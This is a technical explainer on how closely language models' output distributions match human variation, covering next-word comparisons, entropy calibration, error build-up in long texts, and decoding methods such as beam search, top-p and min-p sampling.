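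Averages also hide large errors within one model, whose answers can be much less varied than people's on some prompts and much more varied on others. For "The mother was against swearing, calling it a", 86% of people wrote "sin", but no word made up more than 23% of GPT-4o's answers, so the TVD is at least 0.63. For "The elite country club was luxurious and", the most common human answer was "expensive" with 26%, but GPT-4o wrote "exclusive" 96% of the time, so the TVD is at least 0.70.

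Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, is an exception to the pattern of flat base models and sharp chat models. Its entropy was 0.40 bits too high on the English sentences, although Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues gave it the bare sentence opening and not a chat request. ChatGPT and Mistral also received different instructions from the base models, and neither test included the base version of the same model. These comparisons alone therefore can't show that post-training caused the sharpness.

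Matched pairs of models are better evidence on that point, and some are more recent. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) had models choose one of 30 numbers. The base version of gemma-3-4b, a Google model from 2025, had a TVD of 0.135 from an even spread, and the instruction-tuned version had a TVD of 0.966, almost the maximum possible. People also have favourite numbers, though, so an even spread isn't a human reference distribution.

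### What the scoring methods do to the figures

Some researchers score only the first token of each human answer, because whole words take more computation. In the sentence about bees, one of Pythia's top continuations is "h", which Jacobs and Grobol read as the probable start of "hive". But "h" could also begin "hornet", so the probability of "h" is an upper limit on the probability of "hive". Even a token that is a complete word can start a longer one. Nair and Oh give the example of "car", which may continue as "carpet", and correct for this by including the probability that a space follows.

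First-token scoring thus overstates the probability that models give to human answers. The 25% that Pythia gave to words with a 75% human share is, if anything, an overestimate. The distortion is limited because about half of the human answers are single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. Ilia and Aziz avoided it by sampling whole words, and they got similar results when they repeated part of their analysis with first tokens.

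Exact matching raises the models' TVD because it treats a person's "hive" and a model's "beehive" as a complete mismatch. It raises the TVD of the human control for the same reason, so the gap between models and people is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

The 0.22 gap between GPT-2 and the control is smaller than GPT-2's real shortfall, because the control compares two noisy sets of about 20 answers, whereas GPT-2's 1,000 draws are fairly precise. In the earlier example of a context with 50 equally likely words, two sets of 20 answers from the same population would have an average TVD of 0.71, but a model with exactly the right probabilities would have an average TVD of only 0.45 from a set of 40. A perfect model would therefore score well below the control's 0.42 on the Provo passages.

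BLOOM, by contrast, is at a disadvantage because it was sampled only 40 times. With that few draws, even a perfect model would have a TVD of 0.57 in this context, so BLOOM's lead over GPT-2 may be somewhat larger than it appears. Ilia and Aziz tried smaller samples on GPT-2 and judged 40 draws a good compromise between compute and error. The small sample hardly affects ChatGPT's result, because ChatGPT keeps giving the same word and so has little sampling error.

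Entropy estimates need more human answers in open contexts too. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues added answers one at a time and found that the entropy settled after about 21 answers on average for predictable English sentences and 67 for unpredictable ones. By this standard, 40 answers are too few for many open contexts. Even their estimates may be a little low, because they counted the entropy as settled once each new answer raised it by less than 0.005 bits. At just under that rate, another 50 answers would add almost 0.25 bits.

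### Uncertainty can match when the answers don't

A model's uncertainty might track how much people disagree even if the model can't predict what they would say. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice opinion polls. They took 2,998 questions from American surveys and asked ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, five base and five instruction-tuned, to choose the answer they most agreed with. They used the next-token probabilities to calculate several measures of uncertainty that are available during generation, without extra runs, and compared these measures with the entropy of the survey answers.

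Most of the entropy-based measures had a correlation above 0.5 with human disagreement in every model. The probability of the top answer, a common and simpler measure, did worse and wasn't consistent across models.

The answers themselves matched poorly. The models' first choice was the most popular human answer on 27% to 43% of questions, against about 27% by chance. Each instruction-tuned model did better on this than its base version. The models' rankings of the options were close to random compared with the human rankings. Similarly, a model that gives "tea" 30% and "coffee" 70% when people split the other way has the right entropy but ranks the wrong answer first.

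A correlation of 0.5 means that the model's entropy and human entropy tend to rise together, not that they are equal. Some of the correlation may come from the number of options, since a question with six possible answers allows higher entropy than a yes-or-no question for both people and models. The result supports using a model's entropy to flag multiple-choice questions on which people are likely to disagree, but not using its probabilities to estimate how many people would choose each answer.

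## Matching human variation over whole texts

The previous section's comparisons cover only the next word, and the same method fails on much longer texts. Suppose a model's log loss is 3 nats per token. A typical text of 100 tokens then has a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰, so nobody will ever draw the same one twice. Ten stories by people and ten by a model will have none in common, and the total variation distance (TVD) between the two sets will be 1. It would also be 1 between stories by two groups of people, or between human stories and those of a model whose probabilities were exactly right, so it can't show how well a model matches human variation.

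Human data are scarce too. Forty people can each supply a word in a few minutes, but hardly any prompt has 40 human stories. Testing a long text one word at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the context is then always human-written. When a model writes alone, each token it draws becomes part of the context for the next, and errors can build up.

Researchers can get around this by collecting a few human responses to each prompt and measuring how much they differ, or by comparing a model's entropy with its log loss, which requires only one human text per prompt.

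### Distances between responses

Two different texts can be more or less alike. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between pairs of human responses to the same input, and between pairs of model responses. If a model varies as much as people do on that input, the two sets of distances should look the same.

On the kettle sentence, we can set the distance between two answers to 0 if they are the same word and 1 otherwise. The average distance between two people's answers is then the chance that they differ, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. For two draws from the 95/5 model it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10, so the model varies too little.

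Longer texts need finer distances, and Giulianelli and colleagues used three, all running from 0 to 1. The lexical distance is the share of words, or short runs of words, that two texts don't have in common. The syntactic distance is the same calculation on parts of speech, so "She made tea" and "He drank coffee" have a distance of 0. For the semantic distance, a separate neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

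They chose four tasks with at least five human responses to each input, and a different model for each:

| Task | Inputs | Human responses per input | Model | Model's variety compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence from English to German | 500 | 10 | OpusMT | Much too low |
| Simplifying a sentence | 2,000 | 10 | Flan-T5-large | Somewhat too low |
| Writing a story from a prompt | 759 | 5 to 92 | GPT-2 large | Moderately too high |
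| Replying in a conversation | 1,028 | 5 | DialoGPT | Moderately too high |

People varied least in translation and simplification, where the meaning has to stay the same, and most in conversation, where many pairs of replies shared no words. Stories that people wrote from the same prompt differed a lot in words and content but not much in sentence structure.

OpusMT varied too little in translation, and DialoGPT varied too much in conversation. Ten translators put the phrase "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten of OpusMT's translations used "vorsichtig reagiert". In one of the conversations, a speaker has to take a business call. People all replied with something short like "Sure! Go ahead." Most of DialoGPT's replies were long statements, and one told the speaker, "You need a friend." Since each task had its own model, the contrast may come partly from the models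 and not only from translation being a narrower task than conversation.

Some of the excess variety also comes from how the human responses were collected. The story prompts are from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where writers can read each other's stories before posting. One prompt required all the stories to take place in the same world. This made the human stories alike, while GPT-2's stories varied more because it had no access to the others. In the conversation data, though, the same person often wrote several replies to one conversation and could make them different on purpose, which would raise the measured human variety.

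As with entropy, a model can have the right amount of variety and the wrong content. If a model finished the kettle sentence with "soup" 70% of the time and "noodles" 30%, the average distance between two of its answers would be 0.42, the same as for people. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore also measured distances between model responses and human ones. That average would be 1 for the soup model, since it never gives an answer that people gave.

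On this test the models did fairly well. When they sampled from their unaltered probabilities, the distances from model to human responses were distributed much like the distances between human responses. On average, each distance would have had to shift by less than 0.1 to make the two distributions equal. Two groups of people differed even less on the three tasks that had enough responses to check. The test is much more lenient than the comparison of next words, where GPT-2 had a TVD of 0.64, because it measures how far apart responses are and ignores what they say. Some bad responses therefore passed. After a marriage proposal in one conversation, for example, DialoGPT's replies had about the right distances, although several were incoherent.

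### Recent models vary less than people

GPT-2 and DialoGPT are several years old, and newer models give the opposite result for stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, with two human stories for each. They used only pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second writer was unlikely to have copied the first. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also wrote two stories for each prompt.

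The test was to decide which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, it was chosen 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference was by a person and the choice was between a human's story and a model's, the human's was chosen only 31% of the time, so people's stories were usually closer to a model's story than to another person's.

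The same thing happens with the kettle sentence. A program that always answers "tea" has an average distance of 0.30 from a random person's answer, while two people have an average distance of 0.42. An answer from the middle of the human range is closer to most people's answers than those answers are to one another. So a low distance from human responses is no evidence that a model varies as people do. Thennal D K and Hatzel think that the strongest models converge on a generic "mean" story of this kind.

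Software made most of these judgements by comparing embeddings of the themes, actions and outcomes that GPT-5 extracted from each story. On 100 test comparisons, it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time, so the method seems reliable enough for a difference this large.

Other recent comparisons mostly point the same way:

- *References Matter* (2025) applied the distances of Giulianelli and colleagues to summaries and found less diversity among models' summaries than among people's.
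- *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared seven models from different families on creativity tests. Their answers were closer in meaning to one another than people's answers were, so using several companies' models doesn't restore the human range.
- *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured 67 linguistic features in five kinds of text. Models tended to vary less than people in four of them and more in spoken conversation, where DialoGPT had also varied too much.

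Nearly all the recent models are assistants, whereas the GPT-2 in the earlier test was trained only to predict text. The reversal fits the pattern of flat base models and sharp assistants but doesn't establish the cause. Thennal D K and Hatzel had to leave out the one base model they tried because it couldn't write a coherent story.

Low variety might mean that a model gives some human responses too rarely or that it never gives them. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) looked for human responses that models never gave. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was as close to it in meaning as its 15th nearest human neighbour typically is to a human response. As a control, they measured how much of the same human sample was covered by a second, equally large sample of people. They tested five open assistants with 7 to 32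 billion parameters.

| Task | Covered by other people | Covered by models, temperature 1 | Covered by models, temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming unusual uses for an object | 89% | 50% | 21% |
| Listing words as unrelated as possible | 89% | 55% | 22% |
| Writing Harry Potter fan fiction | 89% | 53% | 40% |

At least 92% of the models' responses on each task were close to something a person wrote, but they covered only part of the human range. Coverage was lowest for unusual human responses. In the fan fiction, the passages that the models missed were more likely to contain fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

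Coverage is a generous measure, because a single similar response is enough. In 100 draws, the 95/5 kettle model has a 99% chance of producing "coffee" at least once, which would give it full coverage despite its mismatch with people. A model with 50% coverage therefore misses many responses completely, at least in a sample of that size.

### Entropy calibration

A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its log loss on human text. For long texts, researchers estimate the entropy by sampling many texts from the model and averaging the negative log probability it assigned to each token. They measure the log loss on human continuations of the same openings.

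By this standard, the 95/5 model is overconfident on the kettle sentence, because its entropy of 0.20 is far below its log loss of 0.93. The flat model from the previous section, which spread a quarter of its probability over words nobody wrote, is underconfident, because its entropy of 1.87 is well above its log loss of 0.92.

Both faults are easy to see in long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang had Qwen2.5-14B, an open base model from 2024, continue Wikipedia articles, then sorted the passages by entropy. Those below 1 nat per token were repetitive or copied from the training data, and one was a numbered list of tropical storms. Those around 2.5 nats read like an encyclopedia, and those at 5 nats and above were nonsense.

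The 50/50 kettle model is entropy calibrated but doesn't match people. Averaging over contexts allows many more such cases, since opposite errors cancel. Suppose everyone ends a second sentence with the same word, and the 95/5 model gives that word 50% and four wrong words 12.5% each. Its entropy there is 1.39 and its log loss is 0.69. Averaged over the two sentences, its entropy is 0.79 and its log loss is 0.81, so it is almost entropy calibrated even though it is too sharp on the first sentence and much too flat on the second.

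A model can write bad text even when its entropy equals its log loss. A program that ignores context and draws each word according to its frequency in the language meets this condition at every step, but it produces incoherent text. Entropy calibration is most useful for detecting text that gets steadily more or less predictable as the model generates more of it.

### How small errors build up

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that fault in every model they tested. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. GPT-2's perplexity on human web text was 23.7 (a log loss of 3.17 nats), but the equivalent figure for its own long generations was 61.2 (an entropy of 4.11 nats). The log loss and entropy were close for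 the first word, but the entropy rose as the text got longer.

They also proved how bad this can get. Let ε be the average KL divergence per token between human text and the model. Cao and colleagues summarise the result by saying that at step t, the entropy can differ from the log loss by as much as

ε + √(εt)

With ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.01 + √0.01 = 0.11 at the first token. At token 100 it is

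0.01 + √(0.01 × 100) = 1.01

and at token 1,000 it is 3.17. An ε of 0.01 is a small error. On the kettle sentence, it corresponds to giving "tea" a probability of 76% when the human share is 70%.

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits the total variation distance (TVD) between two distributions to √(KL/2). KL divergence adds up over tokens, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 1 nat over a 100-token text, and the limit is then 0.71. Even if a model is nearly right about every next token, this bound only guarantees that its distribution over 100-token texts is within 0.71 of the human one.

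The short formula leaves out constants, so it shows how the possible error grows, but 1.01 isn't a forecast in nats. The full version by Braverman and colleagues includes the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 100-token text, it allows an average gap of about 15 nats per token. The bound rules out nothing at this length, because no distribution over 50,000 tokens can have an entropy above 10.8 nats.

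Braverman and colleagues describe a model that would come near the worst case. It matches the human distribution, except that at each token it has a small chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. If the chance is 1%, its log loss on human text is only 0.01 nats per token higher than a perfect model's, since −ln 0.99 = 0.01. But by the 100th token, 63% of its own texts have switched (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and random words have 10.8, the average entropy at that point is about 8 nats. Training on human text barely penalizes this, because people don't switch to random words partway through a text, so the model is never scored on what it does after a switch.

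### Larger models drift almost as much

Cao and colleagues found that the drift also occurs in models much larger than GPT-2. They tested 19 base models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Given 128 tokens of a human-written Wikipedia article, Reddit story or solution to a programming problem, each model wrote up to 1,024 more. The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from start to finish, while the entropy on their own text was well above that log loss and kept rising.

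They then fitted a curve in which the gap is proportional to model size raised to some power. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means faster improvement.

| | Wikipedia and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia (older) | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (newer) | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

The exponents are therefore roughly −0.1 for text and −0.3 for code. With an exponent of −0.1, cutting the gap to a tenth takes ten billion times the scale. Cao and colleagues state this in terms of training data, assuming that data and model size grow together. With −0.3, the factor is only about 2,000. Even with the better exponent for text, −0.13, going from Qwen2.5's smallest model to its largest, which is 144 times the size, only roughly halves the gap.

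Their explanation is that rare tokens derail the model. They work this out for a very simple model that only counts how often each token occurs in its training data and then draws tokens at those frequencies. If it draws a token that it saw exactly once in training, it derails, meaning that it draws everything after that from a distribution with higher entropy. This is close to the worst case of Braverman and colleagues, but it also gives a reason why the model switches distributions.

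How fast the risk falls with more data depends on how common rare tokens are. In most languages, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i^α, with α near 1. The chance of drawing a token seen only once is then proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the amount of training data. For the programming problems α is 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33 and ten times the data cuts the risk by slightly more than half. For the stories α is 1.11, the exponent is −0.10, and ten times the data cuts the risk by only a fifth. More text always brings in new rare words, and these are again words the model has seen once.

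The predicted exponents are fairly close to the measured ones, which is impressive for such a crude model. But this isn't strong evidence, because there are only three datasets and code differs from prose in many ways besides its rare tokens. For the Wikipedia articles the formula gives +0.09, which implies that larger models do slightly worse, but the newer families did slightly better. Cao and colleagues suspect that a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text helped the newer families, but most developers haven't published enough about their data to check this.

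Assistants can write long, coherent answers even though base models drift this much at any size, apparently because instruction tuning lowers the entropy. In the Qwen2.5 family, it lowered the entropy of the largest models below their log loss, as in the 95/5 kettle model. It also raised the log loss on human text, so the tuned models give less probability to what people write. The pattern didn't hold for Llama 3, whose calibration appeared to get worse with instruction tuning, although Cao and colleagues think the cause may be a fault in how the software split text into tokens.

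### Lowering entropy without raising log loss

Sampling at a temperature below 1 has the same drawback as instruction tuning. In Cao and colleagues' tests, temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the base models' entropy and raised their log loss every time. The usual methods of cutting off unlikely tokens also make text more stable but less varied.

In theory, the trade isn't necessary. Braverman and colleagues proved that applying the right temperature to whole texts, instead of single tokens, makes entropy equal log loss without raising the log loss. This means raising the probability of every possible text to the same power, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, which no computer can do.

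Cao and colleagues found a version that works one token at a time. It gives each candidate token the score

(1 + a) × ln p − a × (expected entropy of the rest of the text)

and applies softmax. The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 leaves the model as it was. An ordinary temperature setting considers only how likely the next token is, whereas this score also depends on where the token leads. "Rooibos" is an unlikely way to finish the kettle sentence, but the text after it may be as predictable as after "tea", in which case "rooibos" loses less probability than an equally unlikely token that tends to end in gibberish.

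The proof assumes that someone can train a predictor of future entropy that is accurate on new text. This seems plausible, since neural networks are good at predicting a single number from a text, but nobody has shown how accurate such a predictor would be. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for each candidate token at each position, which comes to 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens. Cao and colleagues therefore offer the procedure as evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, not as a usable method.

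Approximations that look only a few tokens ahead take less computation. Braverman and colleagues looked one token ahead with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and the perplexity of its long generations fell by almost 20 points. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, look four tokens ahead. To save time, they first work out which candidates could win the draw, so they usually have to calculate the future entropy of only a handful. The entropy of the resulting text stayed close to the target, while the usual cut-off methods consistently missed it.

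A GPT-5 judge also preferred these stories to ones from a well-tuned cut-off method 58% of the time, and the stories shared about as few phrases with one another as human stories do. However, phrase overlap measures only variety in wording. The recent models that Thennal D K and Hatzel tested rarely repeat whole sentences, but their stories still have much the same plots.

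## Why the most likely text is not typical text

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody flips it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every flip. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²³, which is 11 million times the probability of any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But only one sequence has 100 heads, and about 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60, so together those have a probability of 8%. About 97% of the time, the number of heads is between 50 and 70.

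The average surprise per flip separates the two kinds of sequence. For 100 heads it is −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits. For a sequence with 60 heads it is

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97 bits

which is also the entropy of one flip. A sequence is typical if its average surprise is close to the entropy. As the number of flips grows, the chance of getting a typical sequence approaches 100%, however strictly we define "close".

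Similarly, if 100 people each have a 70% chance of completing the kettle sentence with "tea", the most likely list of answers is "tea" 100 times. Greedy decoding always produces that list, but we should not expect to collect it from people.

### Likely text and good text

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, hypothesize that text people find natural has a total surprise close to the model's entropy. Text with much less surprise is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

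They tested this on stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, generated with several ways of choosing tokens. Five people rated each text. The surprise of human texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts had much less surprise. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than the rest. However, fewer than 5% of the texts were above that range, so the ratings are good evidence that people dislike very predictable text but weak evidence about very surprising text. Also, because texts end, the theorem about coins doesn't strictly apply to them, since it assumes a process that goes on indefinitely.

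The most likely text can be useless even if the model is perfect. Suppose one web page in a million is blank. A typical text of 100 tokens has a probability of around 10⁻¹³⁰, as in the previous section, so a model that had learned the web exactly would give the blank page a probability about 10¹²⁴ times higher. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida and Goyal (2023) make the general argument that a tiny amount of very predictable noise in the data is enough to make the most likely text a bad one. When they searched for the most likely text of a given length instead, the results were more fluent and more on topic. This suggests that the problem comes partly from searching for the most likely text of any length, and not only from the models.

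### Greedy decoding, beam search and plain sampling

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which doesn't guarantee the most likely text overall. Beam search gets closer. It keeps several partial texts, say 16, extends each with every possible token, and keeps the 16 results with the highest total probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared both methods with plain sampling from GPT-2 Large, using 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens:

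| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |

Given a news story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Such loops reinforce themselves, because GPT-2 gave the vast majority of phrases tested a higher probability with each repetition. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts at each step, it often stopped immediately and produced no text. These faults are less of a problem in translation, where the source sentence leaves less choice.

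Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. This may be part of the explanation, but the most likely sequence of tosses of a biased coin is also untypical, even though the tosses are random.

Plain sampling has the opposite fault. In a story about stranded whales, it invented a bird called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together get too much probability. Once the program draws one of these tokens, the rest of the text can derail, as in the previous section.

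### Cutting off the tail

Truncation methods remove the tail before each draw. They rank the tokens by probability, keep some from the top, set the rest to zero, rescale what remains so that it adds up to 1, and draw from that. They differ in where they stop:

- **Top-k** keeps a fixed number of tokens, k.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, adds tokens from the top until their total probability reaches p.
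- **Min-p** multiplies the top token's probability by a fixed fraction and keeps every token at or above the result. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction of 0.05 to 0.1.

The table applies them to the sharp and flat kettle models from earlier sections and to a context with 50 equally likely words. A k of 2 is unrealistically low (40 is a common choice), but it makes the effect easy to see.

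| | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp model: "tea" 95%, "coffee" 5% | Both | "tea" only | "tea" only |
| Flat model: "tea" 45%, "coffee" 30%, 25 wrong words at 1% each | "tea" and "coffee" | "tea", "coffee" and 15 wrong words | "tea" and "coffee" |
| 50 good words at 2% each | 2 words | 45 words | All 50 |

Top-k removes good words where many fit, and a larger k would let in bad ones where few fit. Top-p adapts to the context, but on the flat model it must include wrong words to reach 90%. Min-p does best on the two flatter distributions. On the sharp model, both top-p and min-p give "coffee" zero probability, although 30% of people write it. Truncation can help a model that is too flat but can only worsen an overconfident one.

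On GPT-2, top-p with p = 0.95 brought the perplexity to 13.1, close to the human 12.4, while top-k with k = 40 gave 6.9. Even when the average perplexity is close to the human value, truncation still excludes many words that people use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and counted how often truncation would have excluded the writer's actual token. The share was 18% for top-k with k = 10, 8% with k = 50, and 8% for top-p with p = 0.9. In a separate analysis of GPT-2, the excluded tokens were disproportionately content words. If 8% of tokens are excluded, each independently of the others, a model could reproduce only about one in 4,000 human texts of 100 tokens. The exclusions probably cluster, so the true share may be higher.

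The share of human tokens that the cutoff removed was close to the total probability it removed. With p = 0.95, for example, the removed tokens had a total probability of about 4%, and people had chosen one of them 4.7% of the time. So on human-written contexts, these models gave the tail roughly the right total probability. This is an average, and it doesn't show whether the models divided that probability correctly among the words in the tail.

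Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tried to enforce typicality at every word in *Locally Typical Sampling*. Their method keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the entropy of the next-token distribution until they reach a chosen total probability, so it can drop the most likely token. The flat kettle model has an entropy of 1.87, and the surprise is 0.80 for "tea" and 1.20 for "coffee". The method would therefore pick "coffee" first, and with a target of 0.2 it would keep nothing else. People rated stories made with that target about as highly as those from other methods, but Garcés Arias and colleagues found that it rules out 55% of the tokens human writers chose. The average surprise of human text can be close to the entropy even when the surprise of individual words is not.

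Min-p was designed for high temperatures. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a sentence about rainbows ends with "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% as the next word. At a temperature of 3, this falls to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9% by removing every candidate except "light" and "sunlight".

The benefit of truncation seems to depend on the temperature and the model. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open models on questions with one correct answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered six models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 17 to 38 percentage points, mostly because they rambled until they ran out of tokens or never gave an answer. Truncation recovered nearly all of the loss in the models La Rosa tried it on. In models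 that kept their accuracy, no method beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, the range where most default settings lie. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) addresses the same weakness with a cutoff that doesn't change with temperature.

### Order calibration and shape calibration

All these cutoffs assume that good tokens rank above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested that assumption. They define validity as the total probability a model gives to valid responses, and diversity as

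e^(entropy among the valid responses) / number of valid responses

The numerator, like perplexity, can be read as a number of equally likely choices. If "tea" and "coffee" are the only valid words, the sharp kettle model has a validity of 1 and a diversity of e^0.20 / 2 = 0.61. The flat model has a validity of 0.75 and a diversity of 0.98.

This measure treats all valid answers as equally desirable, so it doesn't measure how well a model matches people. A model that splits 50/50 gets a perfect diversity score of 1, while one that copies the human 70/30 split gets 0.92. The assumption makes sense for picking a random number, but for the kettle sentence, a model would score higher by writing "coffee" more often than people do.

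Banayeeanzade and colleagues then distinguish two ways in which a next-token distribution can fail:

- **Order calibration** means that every valid token has at least as high a probability as every invalid one.
- **Shape calibration** means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses that begin with it. If a model has to name a random US state, "New" should get 4/50, or 8%, because it begins four states, and "Texas" should get 2%.

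Perfect shape calibration implies perfect order calibration, because an invalid token begins no valid responses and so gets a probability of 0. The reverse isn't true, as the sharp kettle model has the right order but the wrong shape.

To test order, they had models answer open-ended requests, such as to write a story, and stopped them at a random point. They took every tenth token among the 1,000 most likely and added each to the text. They repeated this for up to three tokens, which gives a tree with as many as a million branches, because a deeper tree would take too much computation. The model finished each branch by greedy decoding, and a second model judged the result. A token counted as valid if at least one branch through it led to a valid text.

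Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. In one story that began with "In", the 208th-ranked token produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." The 507th produced a good sentence beginning with "Inebriated", and the 35,007th led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle. Any cutoff that keeps the two valid tokens also keeps the invalid one, because it ranks above them.

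Banayeeanzade and colleagues judged each cutoff by its precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid continuations that remain possible. Even with the best possible cutoffs, improving one meant lowering the other, and this tradeoff got worse from the first added token to the third. Larger models did slightly better overall, but at a precision of 0.8 their recall was still low and didn't rise steadily with size. From their results on 14 models from several families, they conclude that the distributions themselves, and not just the sampling methods, limit diversity.

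The labels are imperfect, since the judge agreed with human annotators on about 81% of texts. To check whether the lost tokens matter, the researchers sampled only tokens labelled valid for the first two steps and then let the model continue normally. The average distance in meaning between responses was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for plain sampling. The results varied a lot, with standard deviations above 0.1, so they are suggestive but not conclusive.

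### How losses compound with length

Small losses at each token compound over a whole text. Suppose a response has 50 positions where a cutoff strict enough to exclude nearly all invalid tokens also removes 10% of the valid continuations. If the cutoff is that strict at all 50, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of valid responses remain possible.

Loosening the cutoff doesn't help much, because the risk of an invalid token also compounds. Suppose 90% of complete responses must be valid, and each looser cutoff lets in an invalid token at least 5% of the time. Two looser cutoffs are enough to reach the 90% limit, since 0.95² is about 0.90. The other 48 cutoffs must be strict, so only 0.9⁴⁸, or 0.6%, of valid responses can still be generated. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that if validity has to stay high, this share falls exponentially with the number of difficult positions. The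 theorem covers every method that keeps tokens from the top of the ranking, including those that choose a new cutoff at each step. It assumes that the difficult positions exist, which the tree test supports for the three tokens it covers.

Exponential loss doesn't always matter to a user, because there are so many valid stories that 0.6% of them is still an enormous number. The loss matters more if the removed stories differ in kind from the ones that remain, as the comparison of meanings suggests they might.

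### Why a higher temperature feeds the tail first

In the first section, a temperature of 3.5 turned the 95/5 kettle model back into a 70/30 one. That only worked because the model had no other words. Suppose instead that it gives "tea" 95%, "coffee" 4.9%, and the remaining 0.1% to 50,000 invalid tokens in equal shares:

| Temperature | "tea" | "coffee" | 50,000 invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
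| 1 | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 78% | 9.4% | 13% |
| 2 | 12% | 2.7% | 86% |
| 3.5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

Raising the temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. Each invalid token remains very rare, but there are 50,000 of them. "Coffee" peaks at about 9.4%, far below its human share of 30%, and at that temperature the model writes nonsense more often than "coffee". In a real tail, the probabilities are less even and some tokens are valid, but temperature can't raise those without also raising invalid tokens of similar probability.

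Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks with a known set of valid answers, such as naming a random US state or writing random digits. Raising the temperature made invalid answers dominant before it made the valid ones equally likely.

If the number of valid words were known to be two, a program could remove the tail first, and a temperature of 3.5 would work again. The researchers tested a version of this by setting the cutoff at each step from the number of valid tokens, without using which tokens were valid. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named states, this gave perfect validity and diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the ordinary cutoffs had failed to find where the valid tokens ended. When the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum, even this cutoff fell short, which suggests that the model ranked some invalid tokens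 above valid ones.

A second theorem shows that the wrong shape is costly even when the order is perfect. It assumes that each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one ranked above it. Suppose this fraction is 0.1 and the top two tokens are valid at each step. They get 90% and 9%, so validity is 99% per step, but the split between them is very uneven and diversity is only 0.68. Over ten steps:

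| | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.99¹⁰ = 90% | 0.68¹⁰ = 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.90¹⁰ = 35% | 0.87¹⁰ = 24% |

Doubling the temperature increases diversity but loses most of the validity. Under these assumptions, as the required validity approaches 100%, the upper limit on diversity at least halves with each additional step that offers a choice. Real distributions only roughly have the assumed shape, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the trade-off occurs than for predicting its size.

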